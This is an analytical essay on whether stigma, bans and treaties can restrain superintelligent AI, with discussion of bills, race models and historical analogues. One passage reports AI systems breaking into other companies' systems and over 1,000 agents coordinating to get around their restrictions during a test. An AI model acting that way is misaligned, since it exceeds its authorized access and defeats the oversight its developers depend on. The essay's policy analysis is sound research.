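One reader thought the comparison with other stigmatized fields failed because AI is so profitable. Companies gain from every small improvement, and they need the same computers for much of their other work. The same reader called human cloning the nearest precedent but thought its benefits had been much less certain than AI's. Miller replied that the benefits of human-level AI were speculative too, and that people would stop believing in them once they thought the technology was evil. His reply works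 for future benefits but is less convincing for a tool that already saves people hours of work.

Another reader expected at least one government to treat advanced AI as a national security issue. Miller answered that the United States was then the only significant competitor, so American companies could end the race by stopping. Chinese companies have since become serious rivals, which makes that answer much weaker.

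A third objection was that the coming backlash would be directed at uses such as fake pornography and fraud, and would not reduce the risk of losing control of more capable systems. Supporters of Miller's approach wanted campaigners to talk more about the companies' ambition to replace human workers, because most people understand unemployment more easily than extinction. Recent polls suggest they were right. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs.

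### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and published the text on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their early summary, defined superintelligence as AI that could match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The introduced version seems narrower. To meet its first definition, a system has to beat humans in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Unlike the prohibition in FLI's statement, the ban would be permanent. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

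The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice that amount to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the pause would cover every leading company. After the pause, developers would need a charter from the department. Casar said the bill would not stop all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

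The broadest part of the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) criticises this part in detail. The first trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

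The bill's sponsors have said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate AI research. If they are right, the bill would outlaw existing products, as Reason magazine concludes, and so covers much more than its title suggests.

In November 2026 Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that then does the same. He thought the bill might attract Republican support. The day before he first called for this ban, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. When an interviewer asked Casar how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it. Engineers already use AI to write much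 of their code, so a workable law would have to specify how much help from AI counts as recursive self-improvement.

Most of the bill is ordinary prohibition, but the language around it is closer to deliberate stigmatization. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". His office is condemning the owners for their wealth and power as well as for the danger, and Sanders was attacking oligarchs long before he took up AI.

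Some people who take the danger seriously oppose the bill or have withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, could accept a pause lasting years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he rejects a permanent, unilateral ban.

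In the week the bill appeared, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He probably would not have adopted the word as a boast if it were already stigmatized.

### Staff and investors

Miller predicted that disgrace would deprive AI companies of talent, in which case experienced staff should be leaving the industry. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire reported that, among employees hired at least two years earlier, 80% had stayed for two years at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, so some of the turnover was movement between rivals. These figures predate the campaign against superintelligence, so they provide a baseline for judging later changes, but they leave out people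 who never applied because they disapproved of the work.

Some researchers have resigned over safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024, saying that the company had put products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma left a safety team at Anthropic in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. Both described their own doubts rather than pressure from public shame.

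Some employees of AI companies also condemn superintelligence without quitting. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several current employees endorsed the Sanders bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". He said this under his own name while working at the company, which suggests that disapproval of superintelligence is respectable inside the industry. It also suggests that even people who fear the result do not yet find working there shameful.

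The sharp rise in AI researchers' pay doesn't show whether the industry has been stigmatized. Stigma should force companies to pay more for staff, but competition for a few specialists would produce the same increase.

Investors show little sign of shunning AI. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, four months after FLI's statement. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, mostly related to AI, and planned to spend well over $600 billion in 2026. The campaign might have slowed this growth, but the increase is still very large.

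### Data centres and elections

Opposition to data centres has had clearer effects. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion between late March and June 2025. Most of the first total was for projects that were delayed rather than blocked, and developers can often build elsewhere. All of this happened before FLI published its statement on superintelligence.

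Residents who oppose data centres usually object to noise, water use and electricity bills. PJM runs the electricity grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of one auction for generating capacity to data centres. Utilities pass much of that cost on to customers. Residents can therefore oppose another data centre nearby because of higher bills, without considering AI disgraceful.

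Politicians have since combined the two causes. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Bannon both oppose data centres. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with experts' warnings of catastrophe. But people could support the moratorium because they worry about household bills rather than extinction, so its popularity would be poor evidence of a stigma on superintelligence.

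The effect on elections is also hard to isolate. Voters may tell pollsters that they oppose superintelligence but care more about prices or immigration. According to an analysis in the newsletter Transformer after the November 2026 midterm elections, AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Data centres are most likely to be an issue in those contests.

### Incidents, threats and company promises

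The Sanders bill followed a series of alarming incidents. Sanders's office cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had broken into other companies' systems. In July 2026, over 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own) coordinated to get around their restrictions during a test, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover it. Sanders announced his bill within weeks of these disclosures and almost a year after FLI's statement, so the incidents explain its timing better than the statement does. The campaign may still have mattered by giving politicians a proposal to take up when the incidents happened.

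Companies' wording has changed more than their plans. In November 2025, about two weeks after FLI's statement, Microsoft announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", which would stay under human control. On the same day, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. This resembles FLI's first condition, but it applies to deployment rather than development. OpenAI had also warned about superintelligence long before the statement. Meta kept the name Meta Superintelligence Labs, which it had given its AI division a few months earlier.

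Several executives say they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collects such remarks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would join, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying". *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in September, technology chief executives urged the United Nations to act. These statements commit the executives to little while nobody else agrees to stop.

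Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 promise to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that stopping alone would leave less careful developers in front. A company afraid of disgrace would have been more likely to keep the promise, or at least to hide the change. Anthropic announced the change publicly, so it seems to have worried more about competition than about disgrace.

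Some hostility toward AI has become dangerous. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that it linked to a former member of the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosecutors said the man they charged had written about AI causing human extinction. Fear of extinction may have played a part, but two episodes can't show whether campaigns make violence more likely. The main organisations campaigning against superintelligence reject violence.

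### Shame about everyday use

Researchers have measured stigma against AI most directly by studying how people who use it at work are judged. In 2025 Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University published four experiments with about 4,400 participants. People expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI. They were partly right, since participants rated employees who had help from AI as lazier than those who had other help or none. In a hiring exercise, managers who did not use AI tended to avoid candidates who used it often. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task.

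This penalty is evidence that people stigmatize AI users, but not that a campaign succeeded. Even without a campaign, people may assume that someone who uses AI is avoiding effort. The penalty also gives workers a reason to hide their AI use from their employers.

Campaigns against superintelligent AI have not stopped AI from spreading. Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more even as their views of it grew more negative. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, the month of FLI's statement, and 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026. Some of them presumably use AI because their jobs require it, so rising use doesn't prove that people approve of it.

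## Whether the earlier cases apply to frontier AI

The campaign against superintelligence is too recent to show whether stigma can restrain AI, so both sides argue from older technologies. Supporters tend to cite poison gas and human cloning, while critics cite nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Several researchers have made such comparisons more systematically, but their conclusions depend a good deal on which technologies they picked.

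### How researchers chose their comparisons

AI Impacts, an American research group, looked for technologies that people avoided or pursued slowly despite a strong incentive to develop them. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from three of them: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for example by reflecting sunlight) and human challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulation backs them up, and that individual scientists can have great influence while a field is small. Research on reflecting sunlight was close to taboo until Paul Crutzen, an eminent climate scientist, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject grew more than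 twentyfold.

Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone in the earlier cases was strongly tempted to go ahead. Cooling the planet might be worth trillions of dollars a year, but nobody could charge for it. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, without earning the manufacturers much extra. AI companies expect customers to pay them, so they have more reason to resist a norm. Many people have also built careers in AI, whereas the taboo on geoengineering took hold when the field barely existed.

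*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in the same ways, and because the cases differ from one another. They include failures as well as successes. For about two decades, the United States treated encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of strong ones. Determined foreign users got strong encryption anyway, American firms lost sales, and the weak "export-grade" versions left security holes that were still causing problems in 2023.

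Vermeer compares two attempts to restrain genetic engineering, one that succeeded and one that failed. In the early 1970s, scientists worried that microbes with recombined DNA might spread cancer, and laboratories worldwide observed a voluntary moratorium. In 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for restarting the work. Scientists also called for restraint on editing human embryos, but He Jiankui edited them anyway in 2018. Vermeer attributes the difference largely to consensus. The Asilomar group was small and discussed a narrow safety problem, while embryo editing involved more money, more people and deeper ethical disagreements. Vermeer infers that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to work unless people first agree on the risks. The Asilomar moratorium is a poor precedent for stigma, because the scientists who observed it intended to resume the work and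 did not consider it disgraceful.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI. Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. For example, in 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that froze one country's lead might fail for the same reason. But Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so the review can't show how often researchers looked at nuclear history and found nothing to recommend.

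### Why visible restraint misleads

Studying only technologies that people gave up can make stigma look powerful even if it does nothing. Suppose there are 100 profitable technologies and campaigners stigmatize 50 of them. Developers abandon ten in each half for ordinary reasons such as cost. A historian who collects only the abandoned, stigmatized ones will have ten cases in which stigma preceded abandonment. To find out that stigma had no effect, the historian would also need the 40 technologies that developers built despite the stigma and the ten unstigmatized ones they abandoned.

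Chemical weapons, landmines, cloning, nuclear power and modified crops are a biased sample, because opponents of all five won at least a partial victory. The sample leaves out technologies that survived early revulsion, such as IVF. The five cases are therefore better evidence of what a stigma does once it exists than of how often campaigners can create one.

There is an opposite bias within AI itself, where public records probably understate how much restraint there is. If a company quietly decides against building something, outsiders may never hear of it. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examines AI systems that developers dropped, using a public database of incidents and a survey of practitioners. It finds that ethical concerns were one reason among many, and notes that researchers have paid little attention to systems that never reached users.

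### What would have to be true of AI

Anyone who concludes from poison gas or cloning that stigma would make AI safer must assume five things: that people can name the dangerous thing, that few actors can build it, that others can detect violations, that rivals will also hold back, and that the lost benefits are small compared with the risk.

The easiest weapons to define are those with an obvious effect on their victims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a treaty against lasers designed to blind people as a precedent for stopping a dangerous new technology. Everyone knows what blindness is, but the paper's draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can check whether a system meets that definition before training it,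 and checking afterwards may be too late. The draft therefore also limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use in training. A limit such as 10^24 operations can define a legal offence, but it is hard to imagine the public feeling disgust when a developer exceeds it.

It is more plausible that few actors can build frontier AI. Training it takes thousands of specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most dangerous research. By comparison, more than 50 countries once made landmines. But using a model is much easier than building one. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with enough computers can run it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports on government tests of one such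 model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone had directed it and given it initial access.

Violations are harder to detect with AI than with gas, which leaves visible victims. Korzekwa observes that anyone can recognise a nuclear power plant under construction, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Hatz cites a more hopeful study by Baker, who thinks inspectors who concentrate on chips could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear arms control has handled before. Stigma might encourage employees to report violations, but the secret Soviet biological weapons programme showed that it can't replace inspectors.

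Whether the lost benefits are small depends on how likely disaster is and how much a halt would reduce that likelihood. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year, so a 20-year halt would mean 20 million more deaths. If extinction would kill eight billion people, the halt would save as many lives as it lost by lowering the chance of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point, counting only people now alive. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Anyone who takes a 10% chance seriously should find the lost benefits tolerable, provided that the halt works. A halt that only changed who built superintelligence might lead to the same 20 million deaths without lowering the risk.

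### Whether rivals would hold back

Critics most doubt the remaining premise, that rivals will also hold back. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine when two countries would each choose to stop out of self-interest. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement against superintelligence.

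In their model, each country decides once whether to race or pause. A country that builds superintelligence first and safely gets 1, and the other gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the AI, and both countries then lose C. Racing against a country that pauses also improves the odds of winning, from 50% to about 82% when the countries are evenly matched and there is little technological uncertainty.

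Suppose that the winner takes everything, so W is 1. If both countries pause, each can expect 0.5. A country that races while the other pauses can expect

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6, so a country that trusts its rival to pause should pause too if it thinks losing control would be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the rival races, a country that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, and C must be about 8.9 before pausing makes sense. The same formulas give lower thresholds under other assumptions:

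| Assumptions, for evenly matched countries | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 0.3, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both countries race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. Between the thresholds, each will pause only if it trusts the other. If one country is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

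The model shows that racing isn't necessarily in a country's interest, but it makes a moratorium look more attractive than it would be. In the equations, somebody always builds superintelligence, even if both countries pause, and pausing removes all the danger. A real moratorium would postpone any gains from superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and safety research might still fail. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including that the model has only two players, allows a single decision and treats each government as one rational actor. They think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when countries set up AI safety institutes and signed declarations but didn't halt any AI development.

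Stigma could change the outcome by making governments take the danger more seriously, which raises their estimate of C, or by making winning less prestigious, which lowers W. But prestige is only part of W, and a government that expects a decisive military advantage may accept being hated for it. Stigma also does least to create the trust that the model requires, because neither country can see whether the other's officials are ashamed. Hatz cites an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop nuclear weapons spreading. Chinese and American leaders would similarly need to believe that superintelligence threatened them no matter who built it.

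### What the proposed treaty would permit

Critics also argue that stigma would backfire, first by harming useful systems. A stigma on "AI" could hold back a program that reads X-rays, much as the stigma on modified crops hindered Golden Rice. Supporters reply that a ban can have exceptions, and Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe possible exceptions in detail in their draft.

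The draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI but make new training runs of more than 10^24 operations illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that. Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission. The treaty's technical body could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing, even for runs above the upper limit, unless the United States or China objected.

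Anyone could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could carry out 10^22 operations in about a week but would need about two years for 10^24. Larger groups of chips would have to be in buildings open to inspectors.

The most controversial part of the treaty is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability threefold every year. At that rate, the amount needed falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. A training run small enough to need no permission could then produce a model as capable as one the treaty originally banned.

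In theory, these exceptions answer the objection, but they require officials to weigh each case, which people stop doing when they stigmatize a whole category. An official who approved a huge medical model might face the same anger as one who approved a modified crop. People can make distinctions when the benefit is obvious, as diabetics did with insulin from modified bacteria, so exceptions for medicine would probably survive better than exceptions for office software.

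### Secrecy and less careful developers

Another objection is that stigma would leave the technology to people who care less about safety. A company that worries about its reputation is more likely to stop than one that doesn't. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% with the careful one and 30% with the careless one. The overall risk is 20%. If stigma drives out only the careful developer, the risk becomes 30% multiplied by the chance that the careless one still builds it. Stigma then reduces the overall risk only if that chance is below two-thirds.

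Supporters can reply that less careful developers need the same chips, suppliers and skilled staff, and that a campaign could make all of these harder to get. This is a good reply for projects that need thousands of chips, but it is weaker for a government with its own data centres, and it fails if better methods let small groups catch up. A campaign could also have the same effect as the encryption controls, which hampered law-abiding American companies more than the foreign users who worried the government most.

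Secrecy would make mistakes harder for outsiders to catch. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy in the early nuclear age damaged deliberation and the trust needed for cooperation. It also failed to contain the knowledge, since Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. MIRI would address this by pairing any ban with inspections and whistleblower protection. If campaigners stigmatized frontier AI years before governments agreed on inspections, the years in between would be dangerous.

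Barnett and Scher (2025), also from MIRI, suggest in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* first building an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring equipment that would let governments halt frontier AI together if they decided to. They favour a halt, but someone who doubts the danger could support these preparations without thinking AI disgraceful. In their judgement, the risk of losing control of AI is low under a halt and high if governments continue to regulate lightly. They concede that a halt would be difficult to implement, would slow AI's benefits and might lock in bad political conditions.

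### Losing the people who make AI safer

Stigma might also drive away safety researchers. There is no good evidence on this for AI, and the closest parallel is geoengineering. Korzekwa notes that opponents objected that nobody had shown geoengineering experiments to be safe, although the evidence was missing because they had blocked even small ones. The same could happen with AI if universities refused to let anyone study dangerous systems, or if safety specialists avoided the companies with the most capable models.

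The usual reply is to stigmatize building more powerful AI systems and honour the people who make existing ones safer, much as the landmine campaign made demining respectable. This works when the two jobs are as separate as demining and making mines, but safety research can make AI more useful. For example, training chatbots on human feedback began partly as safety research and helped make them a successful product. A treaty that allows only approved methods could also block some safety research, although MIRI's draft would exempt safety testing. Supporters of a halt might accept this loss because safety researchers would have much more time.

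### Learning by waiting

Critics also worry that stigma would make people worse at judging which risks are serious. In the survey experiments on weapons, people gave less weight to the number of deaths when the strike was nuclear. Someone who regards all AI as evil may similarly be no more concerned about a model that helps to design a virus than about one that writes poetry. Defenders of a bright line reply that case-by-case judgement also fails, particularly when the people judging stand to make money. Both sides have a point, so it matters whether a rule can change as people learn more.

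*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad. The firm cannot scale back down. People can learn about the danger by using the technology more widely or by waiting. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more than society if the technology turns out well or suffers less if it turns out badly.

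An invented example shows why waiting can be better than scaling up at once. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good, bringing 10 units of benefit a year, or bad, causing 8 units of harm a year, over ten years. Scaling up fully at once has an expected value of 10 units (half of 100, minus half of 80). If society can learn which it is by waiting a year, it can go ahead only if the technology is good, which has an expected value of 45 units (half of 90). Now suppose society would learn nothing by waiting but could learn the answer from a one-year trial at one-tenth of full scale. The trial has an expected value of 0.1 units in the first year. After that, society gains an expected 45 units from scaling up a good technology and loses an expected 3.6 from being stuck with a bad one at one-tenth scale. The total is 41.5 units, compared with zero for a complete ban.

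Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best policy in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The worst case arises when the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, because the regulator then gains nothing from the firm's judgement. If the firm knows more and chooses to stay below the cap, its caution benefits society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the number of possible scales is finite, any other policy with the same guarantee would tempt the regulator to change it later.

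These results favour an adjustable limit over a fixed stigma, but they rest on strong assumptions. The model has one firm and no foreign rivals, and the regulator can always enforce the cap. Harm rises smoothly with scale, so a cautious trial does only limited damage. If a single powerful system could escape control, there might be no safe trial to learn from. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the 2023 request for a pause premature in hindsight, since larger models had not done significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They wrote before AI companies disclosed the break-ins of summer 2026. Those disclosures are the kind of evidence that should lead a regulator to reconsider its cap.

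### Three possible targets

Campaigners could stigmatize all frontier AI, superintelligence alone, or single capabilities such as help with biological weapons or automated self-improvement. Their choice affects how much danger they could prevent and how much benefit they would destroy.

The following figures are invented, but they show how the choice works. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units and that frontier AI brings benefits of 1,000. The gain from stigma is 10,000 multiplied by the risk that the target covers and by the share of that risk that stigma removes:

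| Target | Risk covered | Share removed | Gain | Benefit lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier AI | 6% | 20% | 120 | 300 | −180 |
| Superintelligence | 5% | 20% | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| Automated self-improvement | 4% | 20% | 80 | 100 | −20 |
| Help with biological weapons | 1% | 50% | 50 | 5 | +45 |

Stigmatizing all frontier AI does badly here because it prevents only 20 more units of harm than stigmatizing superintelligence alone, but destroys 250 more units of benefit. This ranking assumes that a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. If the figure were above 125,000, stigmatizing all frontier AI would rank first. People who expect extinction may well accept a figure that high, which helps explain why the loss of useful systems troubles them less than it troubles others.

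The result for superintelligence assumes that the public and developers can tell it apart from ordinary AI. If they can't, stigmatizing superintelligence will lose almost as much benefit as stigmatizing the broadest target. If companies avoid the stigma by renaming the same project, there will be little gain.

AI help with biological weapons is the easiest target for stigma. Biological weapons are already taboo, so campaigners would not need to create a new stigma, and few customers would miss the feature. Testers can also check whether a model gives such help. But some of the same knowledge helps people who make vaccines, and a stigma this narrow would not address other ways of losing control of AI.

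Automated self-improvement is harder to stigmatize in isolation. It may be the most important step towards superintelligence, but the stigma could spread to ordinary programming tools, so the table lists a larger loss for it than for superintelligence. Regulators might do better to require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI than to stigmatize the practice.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

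Moonshot provides a recent example of narrow restraint. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to a model that government testers had judged able to attack weakly defended networks. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

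The removal roughly doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points). General progress in coding probably explains much of the remaining improvement, since a model that understands software well can work out how to break it. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

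Ordinary users seem to have lost little. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding and financial research, and Sebastian Raschka reported in December 2026 that the model led open-weight models on a general index of ability. Security teams may have lost something, because they use the same skills to find weaknesses before attackers do.

Stigma may not have been why Moonshot reduced its new model's hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fear of AI-powered cyberattacks, and a company whose model helped cause a serious attack could expect trouble from governments and customers. Still, Moonshot, a Chinese company in close competition with American ones, gave up some of a measurable ability without a treaty. It could do so without losing much revenue because few of its customers were paying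 for help with cyberattacks. A company asked to give up superintelligence would lose what it expects to be its most valuable product.
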